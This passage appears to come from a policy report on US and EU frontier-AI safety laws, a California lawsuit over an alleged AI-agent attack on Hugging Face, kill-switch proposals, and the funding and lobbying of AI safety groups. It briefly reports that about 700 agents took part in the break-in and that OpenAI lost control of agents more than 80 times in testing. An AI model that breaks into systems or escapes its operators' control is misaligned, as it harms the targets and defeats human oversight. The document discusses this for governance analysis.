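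Some of the compliance work falls on companies that don't train frontier models. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, says businesses that use the models should check their contracts with developers for new safety and reporting obligations. He also describes a narrower Connecticut law on whistleblower protection and internal channels for reporting risks.

### Europe had already created similar work

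The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, more than a year before SB 53. According to CSIS, it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. The European rules start at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and cover social harms such as large-scale manipulation as well as catastrophes. Under the code, the deadline for reporting an incident ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how the company's existing practices match both SB 53 and the European code, according to AESOP Academy (2026). It also covers harmful manipulation, which the American laws leave out. SB 53 probably accounts for only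 part of the compliance work at a company that also sells in Europe.

The code also gave these companies a reason to lobby in Brussels. They objected to compulsory outside evaluation there too, arguing that it went beyond the Act. The final code requires outside evaluation but lets a developer skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the developer can't find qualified evaluators. CSIS finds that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave their views to regulators on both sides of the Atlantic. Staff who had worked on the European rules could reuse their arguments in Sacramento. Companies could also try to reuse the paperwork, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it asked California to count signing the code as compliance.

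### The first big lawsuit used older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its models' attack on Hugging Face. He brought claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He did not seek penalties under SB 53, whose incident rules did not cover the break-in.

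The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days, and that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared "to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

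The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalty would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count violations very differently, though. Bonta has also asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and those orders could cost the company far more than a fine.

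In part of the case, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Transformer suggested in 2025 that the safety policies companies published under SB 53 could later help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. The accounts of the lawsuit don't tie the alleged deception to OpenAI's SB 53 documents, so the case doesn't yet confirm that prediction. But it gives compliance staff a reason to check blog posts and press statements as carefully as the documents the law requires.

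Bonta also announced plans in 2025 for the state to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). They were to help enforce a group of new AI laws, so SB 53 was at most one reason for the hiring.

### Consultation as a second round of lobbying

After a law passes, companies can still lobby the officials who apply it and recommend changes. SB 53 creates an occasion for this each year, when the Department of Technology reports to the legislature on which developers the law should cover, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Companies also take part in consultations before a bill is final. For example, Anthropic commented on the draft report of Newsom's expert panel, which later shaped SB 53.

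Newsom opened a much larger consultation on 18 September 2026. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, including whether to:

- place independent evaluators inside large developers' labs;
- have outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
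- require a "kill switch" for frontier models and regular checks that it works;
- make companies report incidents in which they lose control of a model.

Newsom was responding mainly to the year's hacking incidents and the public alarm about them. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of these ideas came from SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier. The order also gave the agency deadlines in May and December 2027 for carrying out the new laws on outside evaluators and AI auditors, so companies will have more rules to comment on next year.

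Anthropic answered on 15 October and OpenAI on 20 October. The fullest comparison of their letters is *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describe the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

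| | Anthropic | OpenAI | State report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators with access to internal information and the most capable models | Technical evaluations, separate from audits of compliance | Licensed evaluators who send unredacted findings to the state |
| Timing | Company risk reports at least every six months | Audits every year; technical evaluations when serious risks arise | Continuing evaluation throughout development |
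| Stopping a dangerous model | The attorney general asks a court for an order | Developers must build shutdown mechanisms and use them | The state orders an immediate halt, which a court can then review |
| Incident reports | More kinds of incident | More kinds of incident | More kinds of incident; 48 hours for critical ones |

Anthropic and OpenAI agree on much of the engineering, and both doubt that one switch could handle every emergency. Anthropic compares its preferred system to a circuit breaker, which might cut off one agent or one customer and leave everything else running. OpenAI's examples include stopping a training run and cutting an agent's network access. OpenAI also wants to divide the duty to shut systems down among developers, computing providers and the businesses that deploy the models, according to what each controls. For example, a developer that has released a model's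 weights can't always turn off copies on other people's machines.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about who should be able to overrule a developer. Under Anthropic's proposal, a court order could stop a model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). OpenAI did not ask for this power. Anthropic may have preferred a judge to an official because of its own experience. In June the Trump administration had ordered it to cut off foreign users' access to two models immediately (Rozen, *Anthropic fait savoir au gouverneur de Californie que les tribunaux devraient pouvoir bloquer les modèles d'IA à risque*). A court hearing would give a company the chance to argue its case before it had to comply.

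Anthropic also wanted a state-run fund, financed by the companies, to pay the evaluators. The state would rate evaluators on their reasoning and their record of finding risks, and could then make companies use a highly rated evaluator or assign one by lottery or rotation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026). This arrangement would address a conflict of interest. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. Anthropic already gives a METR team access similar to an employee's, so this part of its proposal would require less change from Anthropic than from a competitor without such an arrangement.

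How much either letter influenced the state's report is unclear. The agency suggested that officials consider assigning evaluators, which resembles Anthropic's plan, but auditors had raised the independence problem themselves, and Newsom had asked about on-site evaluators a month before the companies wrote. Anthropic (2026) had been calling for outside evaluation and continuing disclosure since at least June, so officials could have known its views without the letter. The agency went further than either company on emergency shutdowns, where the state could act first and go before a judge afterwards, though it would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

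Some of the other recommendations would reverse concessions that companies won in 2025. Wiener had removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, and the agency wants to cover them and former employees. It also proposes letting the state limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes this as a cap on the computing power a company may devote to automated AI research, and calls the whole plan much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose. The plan still needs legislation. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with it on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

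Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, responded to the report for the company and welcomed its attention to independent evaluation. He held that view before he joined Anthropic, since he had helped lead Newsom's earlier expert panel, which also recommended independent evaluation. Consultation can still favour companies that hire the people governments ask for advice.

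### Does compliance favour large companies?

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups, a strategy he called "regulatory capture". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. OpenAI (2025), also worried about small companies, warned Newsom against creating an AI version of the California environmental law that had made it much harder to build housing.

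Clark has the better argument about SB 53. A company that trains no frontier model has no duties under it. A company that trains one but earns less than $500 million a year doesn't have to produce the framework or the internal-use summaries. It still has to publish a basic transparency report, but that is a small task for a company that can afford to train such a model. As of May 2026, public estimates cited by CSIS put only three models above the computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number was probably higher, since companies often keep their computing totals secret, but very few start-ups could have trained a model that large.

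Sacks's argument is stronger for companies just above the revenue threshold. A framework takes roughly the same effort whatever a company earns. If compliance hypothetically cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.05% for one earning $10 billion. Each framework must also explain how the company approaches "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest developers, which have the biggest safety teams, do much to determine those practices. A start-up that grows past the threshold may therefore have to answer to standards its competitors designed.

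The new recommendations could weaken Clark's defence. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Newsom's office advertises "Baseline standards for all AI developers", while UA.News describes the standards as duties for major developers. If legislators apply the standards to every developer and also require outside testing, start-ups would face costs that SB 53 spares them.

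## Money and staff of AI safety advocacy groups

The groups that campaigned for these laws have far smaller staffs than the companies that must comply with them, and several barely existed in 2023. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) spent $23,000 that year. In 2024 it spent $2.59 million, according to tax-return data on Siviq, a website about nonprofits' finances, and its income rose from about $500,000 to $5.24 million.

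The jump in income makes ARI look richer than it was. At the end of 2024, donors still owed the group $3.1 million in pledges, which accounting rules count as income when the donor makes the promise. ARI's net assets, excluding money that donors had restricted, were $30,427, down from $478,609 a year earlier.

ARI spent a little over half of its money that year on pay and benefits for eight employees. Pay for two lobbyists who knew Congress well came to 28% of its total spending. Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, received about $463,000 including benefits. Satya Thallam, who had worked in the White House budget office and for a Senate committee, earned about $269,000 from May onwards.

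Figures for other groups are less complete. The table's details on Encode and the Secure AI Project come mainly from the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). Those on the AI Policy Institute, which polls the public about AI, come from its appeal for donations on Manifund, a funding platform. Allegiance Strategies (2026), a lobbying firm, reported the payment from the American Security Fund, a small nonprofit working on AI safety and biosecurity. Dashes mark amounts that these sources do not give.

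| Group | Income or spending | Lobbying on record | Known funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Income of $0.5 million in 2023 and $5.2 million in 2024 | Federal: $230,000 in Q3 2024 | Coefficient Giving |
| Encode | – | Lobbyists in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah | Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies, Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Secure AI Project | – | Lobbyists in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah | Does not disclose them |
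| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | – | Federal, since September 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Future of Life Institute | – | Has its own 501(c)(4) group | Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum |
| AI Policy Institute | Charitable side only: spent $1.1 million in 2025, budget of $3.9 million for 2026 | – | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| American Security Fund | – | Federal: $30,000 to one firm in Q2 2026 | – |

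Economic Security California Action and ControlAI don't fit well in a table like this because their total incomes would not show what they spend on American AI bills. Economic Security California Action works on many economic issues, and ControlAI also campaigns in Britain.

### Checking ARI's lobbying total

Legis1 puts ARI's federal lobbying at $2.81 million since April 2024. The true figure is probably about $1 million lower.

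Legis1 also lists ARI payments of $600,000 to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, $240,000 to Mindset Advocacy and $140,000 to Navigators Global. If Legis1 counted this $980,000 in outside fees twice, as it seems to have done with Anthropic's, the real total is about $1.83 million.

One of ARI's own filings, which reported $230,000 for the third quarter of 2024, supports the lower total (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). A total of $1.83 million averages $230,000 to $260,000 a quarter, depending on whether it covers eight quarters or seven, while $2.81 million averages at least $350,000. ARI's quarterly figures could have risen enough later to reach the higher average, so this filing alone doesn't prove that the lower total is correct.

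Legis1's firm-by-firm sums aren't reliable either. ARI's tax return shows that it paid Navigators Global $240,000 in 2024 alone, $100,000 more than Legis1 reports for the whole period. Some of that money may have paid for work before April or for advice that doesn't count as federal lobbying.

ARI has added another outside firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, which registered to lobby for it in an engagement Legis1 dates to January 2026. Neither of the firm's two lobbyists had worked in Congress, and Legis1 interprets the choice as favoring technical knowledge over connections.

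### Who pays

Most of the money comes from a few very rich people, usually through foundations. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025. That was nearly seven times as much as the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave. Only a small part of the $409 million went to groups that lobby.

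Coefficient's spending on lobbying groups is hard to trace. By mid-2025 its public grant lists showed a large contribution to ARI and no other gift to a 501(c)(4) group. Impala, a database for grant-seekers, lists $16.8 million from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund to ARI. If that is right, most of the money must have arrived after 2024, because ARI's total income for 2023 and 2024 was about $5.7 million. But the figure comes from an automated summary that doesn't give the years, so it is weak evidence of how fast ARI has grown since 2024.

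The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller but has backed more of the lobbying groups. Its founding donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, publicly supports limits on AI, including liability laws, "speed limits" and off-switches. The AI Policy Institute says it received about $2.3 million from the fund in twelve months, though the two grants it lists add up to $1.64 million.

AI company staff also give money, but most of their giving isn't publicly visible. Campaign donations are the exception, because federal law requires candidates to report them. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted more than $880,000 in donations from Anthropic employees and more than $300,000 from OpenAI employees by the end of March 2026. None of that money paid for a safety group's lobbyists. Safety groups can keep their own donors secret. Transformer's *AI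 safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) group behind the Public First network, for calling for openness from AI companies while hiding its donors.

Some supporters of advocacy have suspected that donors' investments in AI companies make them reluctant to fund pressure on the industry. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would by default keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in. They donate the shares to a malaria charity so that their policy grants don't affect their own wealth. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. But the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large part of OpenAI, expects to give $250 million in 2026, which would make it the second-largest funder in the field.

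### Why research got most of the money

Tax law makes research easier to fund than lobbying. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity but not to a 501(c)(4) group. Many foundations, donor-advised funds and employers' matching schemes can't or won't give to 501(c)(4) groups. Private foundations also pay a penalty tax on grants they earmark for lobbying, though they may give general support to a charity that does some lobbying.

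Charities can lobby more than many donors assume. Under an optional formula in section 501(h) of the tax code, a charity can use up to 20% of its first $500,000 in annual spending for lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. A charity with a $5 million budget could spend $400,000. A charity may use no more than a quarter of its allowance to urge the public to contact legislators. Balanced analysis of a bill doesn't count towards the limit, so a research institute can publish a study of SB 53 without using its allowance.

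Funders had other reasons to prefer research to advocacy. Failed research wastes money, but failed advocacy can also turn AI into a partisan issue or leave a bad law in place for decades. Research also produces papers that a grant-maker can judge within a year. A lobbyist's good relationship with a committee aide may produce nothing until a bill comes up, and the lobbyist often can't discuss it in public.

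The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that wanted the government to license the most advanced AI, ran out of money and closed in 2025. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. Its lobbying operation was never large. According to Legis1, it reported spending $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 in the second, all of it on its own three lobbyists.

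The Center's former staff blamed themselves and their funders. They said the Center had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding members to disagreements over direction. They also argued that grant-makers held advocacy to a much higher standard than research. They estimated that three times as many people worked on AI governance research as on advocacy, though one thought the ratio was closer to five to one. More than ten fellowships trained people for research, and none led directly to advocacy.

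The gap in money looked even wider. One former staff member guessed that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%. This is compatible with the staffing estimate, which covers only people in governance, because the spending total also includes all the technical research. Both estimates are rough. Many grants never become public, and the estimate for advocacy's share of the money ranged from 1% to 15%. The former staff also wanted donors to give more to advocacy, which could have biased their estimates, although their admissions about the Center's own mistakes make them more believable.

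Large research grants have continued. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026 for general support of Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress. That grant is more than four times ARI's 2024 income.

### Did the bills bring in money?

Several groups were already lobbying when Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The American Security Fund has been a client of Allegiance Strategies since September 2023, the same month the Center for AI Safety Action Fund started federal lobbying. The Center for AI Policy began filing reports that December. ARI registered in March 2024, but its founders had set it up the previous year to influence Congress. According to an OpenSecrets analysis reported by Truthout, the number of organisations lobbying on AI tripled in 2023, so these groups were part of a broader increase in AI lobbying that followed the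 release of ChatGPT.

ARI's income rose sharply in 2024, while California was debating SB 1047. Its lobbying report for the quarter in which Newsom vetoed the bill covers AI governance in general and federal spending on science and commerce. Its tax return describes work with Congress and the executive branch. Donors might still have funded this federal work because the state bill had drawn political attention to AI risk, but there is no evidence of that in the records.

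The Survival and Flourishing Fund provides the longest series of yearly totals, though they cover all its grants and not only advocacy. It gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. The drop in 2025 suggests that AI bills did not draw in much more money that year, even though Newsom had just vetoed SB 1047, California and New York were considering new bills, and Congress nearly barred state AI laws for a decade. The Center for AI Policy also closed that year.

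The recovery in 2026 came from a new donor, Moskovitz, who joined the fund's main round and supplied $29.0 million. Tallinn supplied $34.1 million, about what the fund had given in total the year before.

The attempt to bar state AI laws affected what ARI worked on. Legis1 lists the 2025 budget bill, which for a time contained the ban, among the subjects of ARI's lobbying. ARI hired Neil Hill a month after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, and Legis1 ties the expansion to the debate over federal and state regulation. But ARI was already growing, and its quarterly filings for 2025 would better show whether the dispute enlarged it. It probably did if spending rose sharply between April and June, when the ban was before Congress, and then stayed high.

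In the states, spending and bills are much more closely linked, but often because the spending helps produce the bills. Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the same Nebraska firm within days of each other in early January 2026, the Washington Examiner found. A Republican legislator introduced an AI safety bill there on 15 January. Between January and mid-March, the two groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in the state, not counting their own staff's time. They also registered lobbyists in Tennessee and Utah before similar bills appeared there. The groups were paying to get bills introduced and passed, so the bills can't have prompted the first spending.

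Donors' stated reasons mostly concern elections. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group's organisers attributed the money they say they raised to a backlash against super PACs that attack supporters of AI regulation. Anthropic, which gave $20 million of it, said that "vast resources" had gone to organisations opposing AI safeguards (Pigman, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, 2026). State bills may have affected donations indirectly, since the industry's super PAC targeted Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

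In 2025, a former Center for AI Policy staff member recommended the Secure AI Project to donors who had been excited by SB 1047 and wanted more work at the state level. This was the closest thing to a direct fundraising appeal based on the bill, and the former staffer clearly thought the bill would attract donors. How much money the recommendation raised is unknown.

### The growth in donors' money

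Safety groups would probably have grown even if no state had considered a bill, because their funders suddenly had much more to give. The eight funders for which Manifund has figures for both 2025 and 2026 gave about $566 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.44 billion in 2026. Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 also covers other catastrophic risks, so the increase for AI safety was smaller than the difference between these totals.

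If advocacy had received 2.5% of these totals in both years, its funding would have risen from $14 million to $36 million without any grant-maker becoming more interested in legislation. Only a rise in advocacy's share would show that the bills mattered, and nobody has published a reliable yearly estimate of that share.

Public opinion probably also contributed to the groups' growth. Bloomberg Government cites a 2025 Pew survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The Secure AI Project told the Washington Examiner that public support probably explains much of the interest it gets from legislators. More capable models and the hacking incidents of 2026 gave donors further reasons to worry, though most of those incidents came too late to affect the grants that funded the groups' earlier growth.

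The bills probably affected where the money went more than how much was given. Without SB 1047 and its successors, advocacy groups would have had much less reason to hire a lobbyist in Nebraska, and donors interested in policy would have had fewer choices outside Washington.

### Safety groups and companies compared

In the third quarter of 2024, ARI reported spending $230,000 on federal lobbying, about as much as Anthropic's $220,000 and less than OpenAI's $430,000. All three used the lobbying statute's definition of lobbying, so the figures are comparable.

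Anthropic's lobbying spending then grew well beyond ARI's. Its filings from April 2024 to the end of 2025 total $3.75 million, about twice the corrected estimate for ARI. Axios reported that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In the third quarter it spent $2.11 million, probably more than ARI spent in its first seven quarters of lobbying.

The Washington Examiner puts Anthropic's lobbying since 2023 at just over $5.1 million, but that figure probably includes the same double counting, so comparing it with ARI's corrected total would overstate the gap in lobbying between the two. Comparing ARI's whole budget with a company's lobbying would understate the gap, because the budget also pays for research, rent and fundraising. Even so, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in the third quarter of 2025, more than ARI's income for all of 2024.

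Counting lobbyists avoids some of the accounting problems. Tanglis and O'Grady counted each lobbyist-client pair separately and found 5,016 pairs for companies and their trade groups on AI issues in 2025, compared with 1,094 for all other clients, or 18% of the total. Those other clients include unions and universities, so safety groups account for only part of the 18%. The corporate group is just as mixed.

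Very small groups can be missing from federal lobbying records. ProPublica explains that an organisation with its own lobbyists needn't report a quarter in which it spends less than $13,000, and that filers round larger amounts to the nearest $10,000. The subjects filers list are also a poor guide to effort. Allegiance Strategies named more than 20 bills in its $30,000 report for the American Security Fund, many of which had expired with the previous Congress.

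The difference in resources can be smaller in a state capital. The Washington Examiner called the $50,000 spent in Nebraska considerable for state lobbying. The same sum would have covered less than a week of Anthropic's federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026.

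## How safety groups choose their states, allies and demands

A small safety group gets the most for its money where a legislator already wants a bill and needs help with it. California recognises such helpers as outside sponsors, and three nonprofits sponsored SB 53: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Each bill's outcome then influenced what safety groups asked for next and where they worked, although other events often had the same effect.

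### What a sponsor does

The legislator who introduces a California bill is its author. A sponsor helps write the bill and gather support, and usually finds witnesses for committee hearings and advises the author on which amendments to accept. Sponsors can't veto a change the author accepts, but they can argue against it or withdraw their names from the bill.

SB 1047 also had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, Encode and Economic Security Project Action, a sister organisation of the California group. They supplied many of its specifics, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a sympathetic account. Wiener seems to have sought this help. *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024) quotes the policy counsel of the Center's lobbying arm, who said the Center had set up the arm "partially" because Wiener contacted them. This is unusually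 direct evidence that a planned state bill helped create a lobbying group.

Gorrell's main charge, in a hostile article, was that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company whose compliance tools developers might have bought to satisfy the bill. Hendrycks announced soon afterwards that he would give up his stake. The Center did not sponsor SB 53, and the Secure AI Project took its place. Some of the expertise carried over because Nathan Calvin had moved from the Center's lobbying arm to Encode.

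Economic Security California Action had a different goal from its partners. It had long campaigned for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. When Newsom signed SB 53, its *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) mentioned access to computing power before safety. CalCompute is the clearest case of a partner getting its own provision, though the provision was modest, since the bill only set up a consortium to plan the cluster.

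The sponsors and Wiener also chose supporters who could answer the previous year's objections. Opponents had said that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups, so Encode AI (2025) quoted the head of the AI start-up Elicit and a founder of the company behind Google Docs, alongside the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. While Newsom was deciding, Senator Scott Wiener's office issued a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that quoted both businessmen again. It also quoted the head of Omidyar Network without mentioning that Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies fund Encode.

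### How the demands changed

| Result | What safety groups backed next | What else pushed the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047, September 2024 | Whistleblower protection and CalCompute | Newsom's expert panel had not yet reported |
| The Senate drops the ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports in SB 53 | The panel had recommended disclosure in June |
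| Wiener removes audits and Newsom signs SB 53, September 2025 | Audits in Illinois; disclosure bills in Republican states | More capable models; public support for regulation |
| Illinois passes its audit law, May 2026 | Outside evaluation of risks in Massachusetts | AI agents' break-ins that summer |

The first version of SB 53 was modest. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it protected whistleblowers, required anonymous reporting channels inside companies and planned CalCompute. SB 1047 had also contained whistleblower protection and CalCompute, and neither had been central to the fight over that bill. Wiener and the sponsors probably kept what they could save and waited for Newsom's panel before adding more.

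After the veto, it was unclear whether frontier safety bills would return. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, predicted that states would concentrate instead on broad consumer protection laws like Colorado's.

Encode has given the most explicit account of what it learned from the veto of SB 1047, which would have held large developers liable for catastrophic harm. In TechCrunch's *Why California's new AI safety law succeeded where SB 1047 failed*, Adam Billen, who then ran Encode's public policy work, discussed SB 53's success in terms of "transparency without liability". Newsom's panel barely discussed liability, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, and Wiener's office stressed that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI.

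Because the bill left out liability, opponents lost their most public argument. In 2024 they had warned that developers might go to jail for other people's misuse of their models. In 2025, Transformer reported, they complained about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in newspapers. Calvin thought some of them were "just never going to be happy".

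In TechCrunch's *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*, Calvin called disclosure a "bare minimum" step, which suggests Encode still didn't think it was enough. The change looks more like a judgement about what Newsom would sign than a new view of what the risks required.

The sponsors continued to support SB 53 after late amendments cut provisions from it, including audits. According to the California State Assembly, the same amendments exempted false statements that companies made in good faith and barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves. Encode, one of the sponsors, thus accepted a state ban on local laws after spending the early summer fighting a federal ban on state laws. The two positions are compatible because SB 53 replaced any local rules with statewide ones, while the federal proposal offered no replacement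 for state laws.

Encode linked the wider version of SB 53 to both the panel's report and the defeat of the federal ban. Wiener announced the new provisions on 9 July 2025, about a week after the Senate dropped the ban. If the ban had passed, a stronger state bill might have been worthless. But the panel had published its final report only three weeks before his announcement, which explains the timing at least as well.

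### Audits as a bargaining position

The Secure AI Project supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project called the Illinois audit requirement "the next step in AI safety" in Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. He also argued that stronger state laws improve the groups' position in Congress, because campaigners will not accept weak federal rules in exchange for preemption. By this reasoning, a state law is useful even if Congress later overrides it, as long as Congress has to match it first. Transformer listed auditor accreditation, safety standards and compulsory outside evaluation of models as possible next demands.

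The history of state privacy laws gives safety groups a reason to keep adding duties. When Congress failed to pass a privacy law, technology lobbyists got nearly identical laws through many state legislatures. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as favours to the industry, partly because people couldn't sue over violations. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI's state plan was modelled on this success. If safety groups had only promoted copies of SB 53, they would have helped spread the standard OpenAI preferred.

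Anthropic reached the same conclusion about disclosure. Fernandez told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems because AI capabilities were growing rapidly. That growth is also a good explanation for the groups' new demands, so they might have moved on to audits and evaluations in 2026 even if Illinois had rejected its bill.

Each additional duty that gives the groups more to bargain with also makes the states' laws less alike. This could weaken the coordination between states that MultiState thought could help their laws survive federal challenges.

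The legislators also work together across state lines. In September 2026, five legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws urged the frontier companies to set up a safety framework immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They said this would not replace legislation, but that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

### Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee

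Encode and the Secure AI Project took disclosure bills to Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, all Republican-controlled states, for the 2026 sessions. They shared a lobbying firm in Nebraska and apparently another in Tennessee, according to the Washington Examiner. The Nebraska bill would require companies that operate chatbots to submit and publish safety plans, and the other two had similar requirements.

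The groups also tried to persuade voters. In Utah, Encode commissioned a poll that found broad support for the bill, then used the results in mass text messages asking people to press their representatives. In Tennessee, the two groups ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which relied heavily on another commissioned poll. Polls that a campaign pays for tend to favor its position, so they are weak evidence of how much voters cared.

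In January, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah. Days later, Fiefia introduced HB 286. The groups already had lobbyists in Utah, so work on the bill had probably begun before the donation, but the donation makes it harder to describe the bill as purely his idea. The White House pressed Fiefia to drop the bill. He won his contest for a state Senate seat in June, Axios reported.

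Republican support matters to the groups because the main threat to state laws comes from a Republican White House. The groups had reason to expect some support. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, said that families, religious Americans and workers had "deep concerns" about AI. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a populist right that distrusts the large companies Trump has allied himself with.

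The Washington Examiner called the three campaigns coordinated and said both groups had ties to the left. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, had interned for Cori Bush, a left-wing Democratic congresswoman, and several of Encode's staff had worked for Democrats or progressive organisations. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also gives heavily to Democrats.

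Encode replied that it is nonpartisan and works with both parties. The Examiner acknowledged that Encode has promoted Republicans such as Senator Marsha Blackburn. The Secure AI Project said it was proud to support legislators of both parties.

The two groups hired the same firm within days of each other and promoted near-identical bills, which is good evidence that they coordinated. But companies coordinate in the same way through trade associations. The groups' links to the left are also a poor guide to the bills, which Republicans introduced and which resemble a model that the free-market AEI has praised. The stronger criticism concerns disclosure. Voters in Tennessee who saw the name Tennesseans for AI Safety might not have guessed that groups from Washington and San Francisco ran it, or known that one of those groups keeps its donors secret.

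### Parents, unions and critics of technology companies

The proposed federal ban on state AI laws did more than any safety bill to bring these groups together. Encode says it organised five open letters against the ban in six weeks, on behalf of more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. Parents' groups with no opinion on biological weapons could still object to losing state laws on chatbots, and unions could object to losing laws on AI at work.

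In New York, similar allies campaigned for the RAISE Act itself. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which criticises large technology companies, and the family group ParentsTogether organised a letter to Hochul from more than 150 parents. In an earlier letter, a coalition argued that legislators had failed to regulate social media in time and shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI. Neither letter's argument had much to do with the bill, which concerned catastrophic risks and had no special rules for children.

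So the parents added a lot to RAISE's public appeal, though its text did little for them. They may have expected help with other bills in return. Encode also follows legislation on companion chatbots, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, supported SB 53 while promoting its own child safety laws. In Republican states, child safety has influenced how the groups present their bills. The Secure AI Project told the Examiner that it was "protecting children and the public". Lehane also expected AI safety laws in those states to emphasize children more.

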